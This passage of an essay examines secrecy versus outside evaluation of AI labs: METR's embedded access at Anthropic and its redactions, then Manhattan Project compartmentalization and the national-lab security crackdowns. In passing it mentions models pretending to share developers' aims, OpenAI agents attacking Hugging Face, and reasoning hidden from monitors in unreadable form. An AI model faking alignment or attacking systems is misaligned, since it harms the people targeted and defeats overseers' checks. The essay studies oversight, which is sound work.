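People who hold the selective-access view agree with Aschenbrenner that publishing a training method helps every competitor, and with Kokotajlo that a few dozen employees shouldn't be the only people judging whether a model is safe. They would let chosen outsiders study the secret evidence and publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues proposed this in detail in January 2026. Some of them work for METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could carry out the proposed audits.

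In *An update on independent evaluators*, a post of October 15, 2026, Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as facts about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

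Under selective access, the critic who wants to know how a lab trained a model not to deceive people relies on an evaluator, who reads the training records and tells the public whether the lab's claim holds up. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is competent and independent, saw the right material and could report freely. Anthropic sets nearly the same conditions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company wants evaluators who can tell when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

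Other American developers have accepted the general idea. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so what outsiders see depends on the contract each lab is willing to sign.

### Bank examiners and Anthropic's three tiers

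Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to catch problems before they hurt the public. The comparison explains why an evaluator would want to work on site, where they can hear about a problem that nobody has written up and ask about it the same day.

The comparison with bank examiners works less well once the review is over. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can demand records and order a bank to change its conduct, so the agency can act on its findings while keeping most of them confidential. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it relies mainly on what it publishes. A redaction therefore weakens METR more than confidentiality weakens a bank regulator.

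Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who can block publication | What Anthropic can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic, which must approve the findings | Anything, since it can refuse approval |
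| Second | More information | Nobody | Some information, though the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | Nobody | Information in narrow, predefined categories, with the same right to challenge |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

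Those three exceptions limit what METR can learn, and Anthropic's redaction right limits what METR can tell the public. Anthropic can make METR remove information in the agreed categories from a report, but it cannot veto the report. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

Withholding the architecture is easy to defend on security grounds, but it could hide a risk. Suppose a lab adopted a design in which a model reasoned less in text and more in numbers that people can't read. Evaluators who look for dangerous plans by reading that text would badly need to know about the change.

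### What METR found at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the most thorough test of selective access so far. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work started before the October 15 terms, and Anthropic treats it as separate from the embedded team.

Between August 12 and October 29, METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff on the work and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* show that METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount, internal surveys and documents on what AI systems had contributed to research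 without human help. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met with METR frequently. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some especially sensitive topics.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, a range it judged from all the evidence. One measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

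The interval does not account for every choice METR could have made in its analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the all-developer estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

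Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider with access only to the public models would have missed part of the speedup.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, but describes that figure as very uncertain. If the causes simply add up, a doubled pace would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and an employee who writes code 12 times as fast may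 still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It changed its mind several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it is not confident in its present view. These changes are a good argument for deep access, since an evaluator who had received only the first batch of data would have reported a different answer. For the same reason, METR might have reached a different conclusion if it had seen the data that Anthropic withheld.

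### The evidence the public didn't get

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than it has under the October 15 terms. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the published report isn't transparent about the evidence and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

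Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about.

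The roadmap argument is convincing for some of the evidence. A rival that knew which obstacles Anthropic had overcome, and which had turned out not to matter, could avoid a lot of wasted work. The argument is less convincing for evidence that would show how fast Anthropic is moving but not how. McCandlish also gave a commercial reason, when Anthropic was about to go public. Readers can't tell which redactions help prevent a faster race and which only protect Anthropic from its competitors.

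Outsiders can at least examine the benchmark estimate, because METR published its interval and explained why other methods gave different answers. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi, so they have little way to judge METR's claim that there is no obvious obstacle to faster progress. That claim matters more than an exact figure for the past year when deciding whether to slow AI development.

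The October 15 terms could lead to a fuller report next time, depending on what the predefined categories contain. Anthropic gives training and compute as examples of commercially sensitive information, and much of METR's evidence was about both. If the categories include them, Anthropic could remove much the same material again, though METR could publicly disagree.

A shorter document that METR published on the same day is better evidence that selective access can keep a company honest. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had produced a significant speedup, but one below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would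 have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Nobody who had read only the public report could have found this discrepancy. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the review, yet METR was able to publish its criticism. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on an employee survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions. Despite that criticism, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access five months after the review. However, both criticisms concerned what Anthropic had written, and accepting them didn't require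 it to delay a product.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders investigating an accident need different evidence. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, outsiders needed records of what the models had done and, if possible, why. On August 26, METR published a brief inquiry into how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Other labs can learn what to look for from an inquiry of that kind without learning how to train a better model. Incidents may therefore be easier to investigate publicly than research progress, because the facts that explain how fast research is moving are often trade secrets. An account of how the agents broke in could still expose weaknesses in a lab's defences, which gives the lab a reason to ask for redactions. A brief inquiry also can't establish how often such behaviour occurs when nobody is attacked. In a July 28 post, METR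 set out which questions a thorough external investigation should answer and what access the investigators might need.

OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published reports on the attack on the same day as METR's inquiry. But outside reviewers and the labs disagreed about how much control a lab should keep. In October, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said a major difficulty was that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed the idea of embedded evaluators in September, but the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur,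 mais impose des limites* reported in mid-October that OpenAI had yet to present a plan of its own.

METR proposed general rules on October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The private interviews could matter most in a compartmented lab. Employees might tell an evaluator about concerns they would hesitate to raise in front of a manager. An evaluator who talks to several teams might also see a pattern that no single team can see.

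### Can six people check a company they depend on?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people can't audit a frontier lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Other security specialists in the same article welcomed the arrangement, and one called it the best news he had seen all week.

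Krell is probably right about general oversight. Two and a half people managed to study one question in eleven weeks, with help from Anthropic's own experts, but that doesn't show that six people could notice a problem nobody had mentioned to them. A small team will do better by following a few decisions closely than by trying to read everything. It should then say what it didn't examine, so that readers don't assume it approved of the rest.

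Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can take back the only authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest.

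The point about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic chose METR, and could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report or let it continue with less useful access. Only a law could guarantee access that a lab can't withdraw. In a 2025 pilot review, METR relied on documents Anthropic supplied, written answers and interviews with employees, and it acknowledged afterward that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Evaluators who can search internal systems themselves are harder to mislead, but a company that wanted to hide something could still keep it out of those systems.

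The personal ties are harder to assess. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics also attack some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. An evaluator might be too lenient because of friendships with lab employees, or too alarmed because of a prior belief that AI is dangerous. Using evaluators with different backgrounds would help with both problems more than replacing METR with another single organisation.

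METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, which avoids one obvious conflict of interest because labs can't threaten to withhold its income. It relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August. But the labs give it access and free use of their models, and they could still shut it out, which would make this work impossible.

Under a different arrangement, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. If paid evaluation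 grows at that rate while donors fund the alternative, most people checking labs may soon work for firms that the labs pay. Critics quoted by Tom's Hardware compare this to the conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to evaluate the labs instead.

On the security-first view, every evaluator is also another person to recruit and another organisation to hack. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near-misses. Giving the embedded team Anthropic's own computers should reduce this risk, since the material can stay on Anthropic's systems. The team also adds only six people to a large lab, far fewer than the 10,000 outside researchers Kokotajlo wants.

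### What would show that it works

One useful test would count the problems that evaluators find. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's safety staff recorded 40 incidents in a year and METR, without seeing that list, recorded 20, of which 10 were on both lists. METR would have caught a quarter of the incidents Anthropic knew about. If it also caught a quarter of all incidents, there were about 80. The two lists together contain 50, so both groups missed about 30. The true number missed would be higher if both relied on the same monitoring software, because they would tend to overlook the same things. A lab and its evaluators could do this calculation with real figures and publish the result without revealing any training methods.

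Another evaluator could also read METR's full report, under the same confidentiality terms, and say whether the public version is a fair summary. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, an idea he credits to Kelsey Piper. Or Anthropic could release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when rivals would have less to learn from it. If readers saw that the evidence supported METR's conclusions, they would have good reason to trust METR's next redacted report.

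METR's forecast will be testable sooner. By late 2027 it should be clear whether Anthropic's progress ran into a bottleneck that METR didn't find, though a single forecast can be right by luck.

A finding against Anthropic's interests would be more informative. For example, METR might conclude that a model was too dangerous to release when Anthropic's revenue depended on releasing it. If Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion with enough evidence for readers to follow the reasoning, delayed the release, and kept working with METR afterwards, the case for selective access would be much stronger.

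## Did compartmentalization slow the Manhattan Project and silence dissent?

People arguing about secrecy in AI often cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner uses it in Situational Awareness to defend keeping results from an enemy, and Kokotajlo uses it to show that secrecy can hide a project from Congress without hiding it from spies. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing but went on sharing results with one another. Soon afterwards, officials began to limit what the physicists could tell their colleagues.

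### Physicists censor themselves

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might spread through the uranium and release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about chain reactions for five years, wanted physicists not to publish such results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disagreed. As Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

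By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi believed that publishing was part of scientific morality, but he agreed to delay the papers when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, then visiting the United States, doubted that physicists could hide important results from military experts, but went along with the attempt and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing. He was more flexible than he sounds in a line Aschenbrenner quotes, in which Teller remembered him insisting "that secrecy must never be introduced into physics".

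Szilard and his friends wanted to delay publication while letting physicists keep talking to one another. Authors would still send papers to journals, which would record who had made a discovery first but print the papers later. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Szilard later suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would lose a chance to make their names.

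The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris would not join. The group had already reported that neutrons were released, and it expected someone else to publish the next result if it held back. It also needed recognition to raise money for work on nuclear power, and a mistaken American press release led it to believe the secret was out. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

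On April 22 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about uranium, and official research followed there and in Britain. Publication therefore helped start the German programme that Szilard feared.

The physicists were better at withholding results in 1940. Szilard held back his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed one predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, whose nuclei could also split. Turner had not realized that this element offered the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the graphite measurements in Aschenbrenner's example secret, and gave way only after his department head,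 George Pegram, sided with Szilard. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium without connecting it to the research on splitting nuclei, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee of scientists. The committee released the harmless papers and showed the rest to a limited number of researchers, all without government involvement.

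Weart says that publishing the graphite measurements "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Aschenbrenner makes a stronger claim, that the Germans' own measuring error doomed their project. Weart's caution seems right, because nobody knows whether the Germans would have trusted an American figure over their own.

### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025), he says he wanted people to understand their own part of the work, "that, and nothing more". According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

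Groves feared that an enemy could assemble the secret from scraps such as stray phrases, names and places (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *Security and Secrecy*). He also claimed that compartments made the project more efficient by keeping people to their own jobs. He had a point about much of the workforce. Groves understood that science was crucial but only one of the project's many components (Goldberg 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*), and someone welding pipes in a uranium plant had little use for nuclear theory. The efficiency argument is much weaker for people working on problems that nobody had yet solved.

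Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was an exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists needed weekly talks and other exchanges to solve difficult problems. Groves allowed the leading scientists to have these discussions as long as they kept them within the laboratory.

Before Los Alamos was ready, Richard Feynman, then a young physicist, saw how much such exchanges could help. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he describes going from group to group at the Chicago laboratory to learn what each was working on. He asked one group why it didn't try a different method, and half an hour later it had solved a problem that had occupied it for three months.

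The openness at Los Alamos didn't extend to everyone. The Army had sent young recruits with engineering skills to run calculations on IBM machines, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the work. By Feynman's account, the group then finished nine problems in three months.

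That is nine times the earlier rate, though elsewhere in the same account a colleague puts the group's output at nearly two problems a month, which would be about six times. Other things changed besides the explanation. The previous supervisor had become absorbed in playing with the machines and stopped supervising, and the group later learned to run several problems at once. Still, Feynman credits the recruits with inventing several of the improvements once they understood the purpose, so the secrecy had deprived the project of their ideas as well as their enthusiasm.

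### Did secrecy delay the bomb?

Senators heard in late 1945 that a narrow security policy had delayed the project by 18 months, and that without the delay the bomb could have been used against Germany. Szilard gives the most specific account of how secrecy could have caused a delay.

Only a rare form of uranium, uranium-235, is suitable for a bomb. At Columbia, Szilard and Fermi studied the chain reaction, while the chemist Harold Urey studied how to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Szilard says Urey had orders not to discuss with them the possibility of preparing substantial amounts of it. To tell the government that a bomb was practical, someone had to compare how much uranium-235 it would need with how much a plant could produce. Szilard writes that because of compartmentalization "we failed to put two and two together". In Britain, where physicists could discuss both sides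 of the problem, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out in the spring of 1940 that enough uranium-235 could be separated. The British told the Americans in 1941, and Szilard says the American work got high priority only after that.

The order to Urey cannot be evidence against Groves, who took charge more than a year later. It also can't easily explain a delay of 18 months. Szilard places the order after November 1940, when Columbia's government contract began, and the British warning came in mid-1941. The order can therefore account for at most about eight months, and only if the Columbia group would otherwise have made the calculation immediately. In 1941, Fermi was still more interested in reactors than in bombs.

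Szilard himself describes longer delays with other causes. No American experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium took place between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, partly because the physicists were waiting for $6,000 that a government committee had promised them. In June 1940 Lyman Briggs, who chaired that committee, dissolved a group of scientific advisers because some of them, including Fermi and Szilard, were not citizens of long standing. Briggs feared that Congress would investigate if the money was wasted. Szilard says that dissolving the group stopped the work for another six months.

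Officials also knew early that a bomb might be possible. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, records that the committee mentioned a bomb in its report of November 1939. But the government lacked a convincing estimate that it could make enough uranium-235.

Secrecy did play a part in the delays. In 1940 Alexander Sachs, who had carried Einstein's letter about uranium to President Roosevelt, asked why Szilard and Fermi were not coming to a committee meeting. Briggs replied that the matter was secret, even though the two had produced the figures. They did eventually attend.

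Szilard's account is therefore good evidence that compartmentalization can prevent a discovery, but weak evidence that it delayed the bomb by anything like 18 months. The British success makes his explanation more plausible, though Britain was already at war and its physicists had other reasons to take the idea seriously.

### Uranium storage at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization most clearly harmed safety. Staff at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where plants separated uranium-235, kept mismeasuring how much of it their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos didn't help. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, asked to go and see what they were doing. According to Feynman, the Army at first refused because it wanted to keep Los Alamos information in one place.

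Segrè eventually went and saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They said they did, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium. Feynman estimated that a chain reaction in water could start with about a hundredth as much material. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, though it wouldn't have destroyed the town as a bomb would.

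Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the storage even worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes piled in one room but not those on the other side of the wall, and neutrons could pass between the two piles.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman thought nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. Using a sentence Oppenheimer had given him, he told the colonel that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

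Other accounts support the outline of Feynman's story, though he was telling a good story about himself decades later. The Nuclear Museum confirms that he helped engineers calculate how to store the material safely. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* reports that drums stood in potentially unsafe arrangements in several buildings, and cites James Gleick's biography of Feynman as saying that one plant was heading for a catastrophe. Since there was no accident, nobody can say how likely one was.

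Workers at Oak Ridge were like a researcher in a compartmented lab who doesn't yet know what to ask. They did not know that the arrangement of boxes could matter, and the scientists who did know had never seen the boxes. Segrè discovered the danger while trying to fix a measurement problem. A better procedure for approving requests would not have helped, because nobody had a request to make. But the remedy required much less than full openness, since the engineers needed to learn how neutrons behave but not how to design a bomb. An inspector with permission to visit both sites could have found the problem earlier.

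### What the spies prove

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and Theodore Hall, who was hired at 18, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. Both worked at Los Alamos, where scientists talked most freely. Fuchs lived in the same dormitory as Feynman and lent him his car, which Fuchs also used to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

Their spying proves that vetting, a fence and censored mail were not enough to protect a laboratory with open internal discussion, but not that compartments would have been enough. Fuchs worked on the theory of the explosion, so he would still have learned many of the secrets he passed on under a strict need-to-know rule. He had also spied in Britain and New York before he reached Los Alamos. Compartments would have limited what he learned about other people's work, but working out by how much would require comparing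 his reports to the Soviets with what he needed to know for his own job.

Soviet intelligence had good reason to concentrate on Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, so the presence of two spies there does not show that the other sites were safer.

Some of the security at Los Alamos was misdirected. Censors removed a shopping list from a letter by Feynman's wife because they took it for a code. The laboratory kept documents about the bomb in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and Feynman found that he could tip a cabinet back and pull papers out through the bottom. The locks improved, but people still found ways around inconvenient rules. After the war, armed guards protected the document library. An official who decided which papers to declassify got tired of going there and kept copies of everything in nine cabinets in his office. Feynman opened one by guessing that the combination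 was the first six digits of the mathematical constant *e*, and the same combination opened the other eight.

### Who heard the objections

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard, now at the Chicago laboratory, began to ask what the bomb was for. He says that because of secrecy, scientists could not discuss the matter with any official ranked between the heads of the project and the President. He wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt warning of a nuclear arms race with Russia. Albert Einstein agreed to write a letter of introduction, although Szilard could tell him only that there was trouble ahead.

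Roosevelt died before the memorandum reached him. President Truman's appointments secretary read it and sent Szilard to James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use. Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state, thought the bomb might make Russia easier to manage. When Szilard said that Russia might soon build its own, Byrnes answered that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard doubted that anyone could responsibly say this of such a vast country.

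The argument had therefore reached an influential person, Byrnes, who rejected it. But secrecy made it harder for him to judge, because he was relying on Groves for information about Russian geology that he could not check with outside geologists without risking the secret.

When Szilard returned, the Army complained that he had breached security by handing Byrnes a secret document. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, then set up a committee under the physicist James Franck. Its report, now known as the Franck Report, opposed a direct military attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb first. The report went to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, though Szilard never learned whether Stimson saw it. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, who included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton, considered a demonstration but saw no acceptable alternative to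 military use.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. The first version, dated July 3, opposed using atomic bombs at that stage of the war. A milder version, dated July 17, had 70 signers and asked Truman not to use the bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Franck and others would sign only if the petition went through official channels. Szilard feared that someone would file it away until the war was over, but he agreed.

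| Date in 1945 | What happened to the petition |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Szilard asked Compton to forward it |
| July 24 | Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols and urged speed |
| July 25 | Nichols delivered it to Groves |
| August 1 | Groves sent it by messenger to Stimson's office |
| August 6 | The United States bombed Hiroshima while Truman was at sea |

Most of these dates, as given in the edited version of Szilard's recollections, come from a 1963 magazine investigation, which found that the petition never reached Truman. The secretary of the Interim Committee wrote in 1946 that the question of whether to use the bomb had already been settled and that "no useful purpose would be served" by forwarding the petition.

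The chain of command, rather than secrecy, stopped the petition, since everyone who handled it already knew about the bomb. But secrecy kept the signers from taking their case to Congress or a newspaper, because doing so would have revealed that the bomb existed. Truman might well have ignored the petition even if it had arrived in time, since his advisers had already rejected similar arguments.

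After Hiroshima, officials did use secrecy directly against the petition. Szilard had it declassified and told the White House that he intended to publish it. Groves then wanted it marked "Secret" again. An Army intelligence officer wasn't certain why, but assumed it was because the petition might lead readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project. Szilard complained that the Army was treating anything that might hurt a government body's prestige as secret. The petition was finally declassified in 1957.

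Open discussion didn't necessarily produce more dissent. People at Los Alamos could discuss physics freely with one another, but the CERN Courier notes that few of them questioned whether to continue, although Germany was close to defeat and they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb programme. He later recalled agreeing to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so they did not hear why he had quit.

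Dissenters also risked looking disloyal. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* reports that Groves saw Szilard as a troublemaker at best and an enemy agent at worst. When Groves handed the project over to civilians, he warned their chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had doubts about some of the staff. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein says he thinks they probably included Szilard and perhaps even Compton, who had worried security officers by being indiscreet and signing too many petitions.

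### A single case

The evidence about how much compartmentalization hurt the project is thin and comes largely from people with a stake in the answer. Szilard had fought the Army for years, and Groves was defending his own record. Groves also kept things off paper because he considered it a security hazard, as he explains in the Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*. That may have been good security, but it left historians with fewer documents for reconstructing delays and disagreements.

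The best comparisons within the project are of the same people before and after someone explained their work to them. Both the computing group and the Oak Ridge engineers did better work afterwards. These cases support telling people the purpose of their work and letting someone look for dangers across compartments, but they can't be used to estimate a slowdown for the whole project in place of the 10% Aschenbrenner assumed. The project might have finished sooner without Groves's rule, so the bomb's success doesn't show that the rule caused little delay. Nor does the spying by Fuchs and Hall show that Oppenheimer was wrong to want open discussion, since Los Alamos might have finished later without it.

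The war also makes the Manhattan Project a poor guide to what researchers will tolerate. Many of its scientists accepted the restrictions because they feared a German bomb and expected the project to end. The American nuclear laboratories in peacetime are a closer comparison with an AI company, because they still guarded secrets but their scientists could more easily leave.

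## Did security crackdowns damage science at US national laboratories?

The US Department of Energy owns the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Between 1999 and 2004, their scientists faced FBI investigations, new limits on foreign visitors, lie-detector tests and, at Los Alamos, a months-long shutdown. Reports by commissions and auditors make this the best-documented case of a government tightening security on working scientists. They showed that the crackdown hurt morale and took up a lot of working time. The evidence that it drove scientists away was much weaker, because budget cuts and a technology boom hurt recruiting in the same years.

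### The spying allegations of 1999

In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information about seven American warheads. In June a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), led by former senator Warren Rudman, praised the Department of Energy's scientists but condemned its record on security. The panel blamed a "culture of arrogance" at headquarters and in the laboratories, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. It also considered the weapons laboratories' computer networks "riddled with vulnerabilities", according to Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999).

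The department already knew about these problems. Rudman's panel reviewed about 115 investigations and reports dating back to 1979. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, by two former members of Congress (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), points out that many of them had found the same faults. Because the department had ignored advice for twenty years, Congress had good reason to doubt that more advice would work.

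The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos, over the loss of information about the W88 warhead. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 felony counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. They never charged him with espionage, and the information was not classified at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The case ended with a single felony count, as The Daily Princetonian's *For Asian Americans, Lee case raises spectre of racism at U.S. labs* (2000) recounts. Asian American academics accused the government of ethnic targeting, and the same complaint arose later under the Justice Department's China Initiative.

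### Limits on foreign visitors

Although Lee was a citizen, much of the political response concerned foreigners. Some members of Congress wanted to ban foreign scientists from visiting the laboratories or working on unclassified projects there. In May 1999, *Statement on Scientific Openness and National Security* (Alberts, Wulf and Shine, 1999) warned on behalf of the national academies that restrictions on visitors could impede scientific progress. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the House rejected the ban in June but voted to tighten security in other ways.

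The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) reported that the three weapons laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors and longer-term guests in 1998. About 1,824 of them came from countries the government considered sensitive, including China and India. Perhaps 70 to 75% of the three laboratories' work was unclassified. All of the Department of Energy's laboratories together did only 1 to 2% of the world's research, so they needed ideas from elsewhere.

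The department still admitted visitors but tightened its rules, which required intelligence agencies to check some visitors' names. It aimed to finish each check within ten days, but the academies' committee understood that recent checks had taken far longer. Delays like that can end a collaboration even if no one refuses a visit. The 1998 count shows how many visits the new rules could affect, but it covers the year before the crackdown, so it can't show how many visits the rules prevented or how often delays ended a collaboration.

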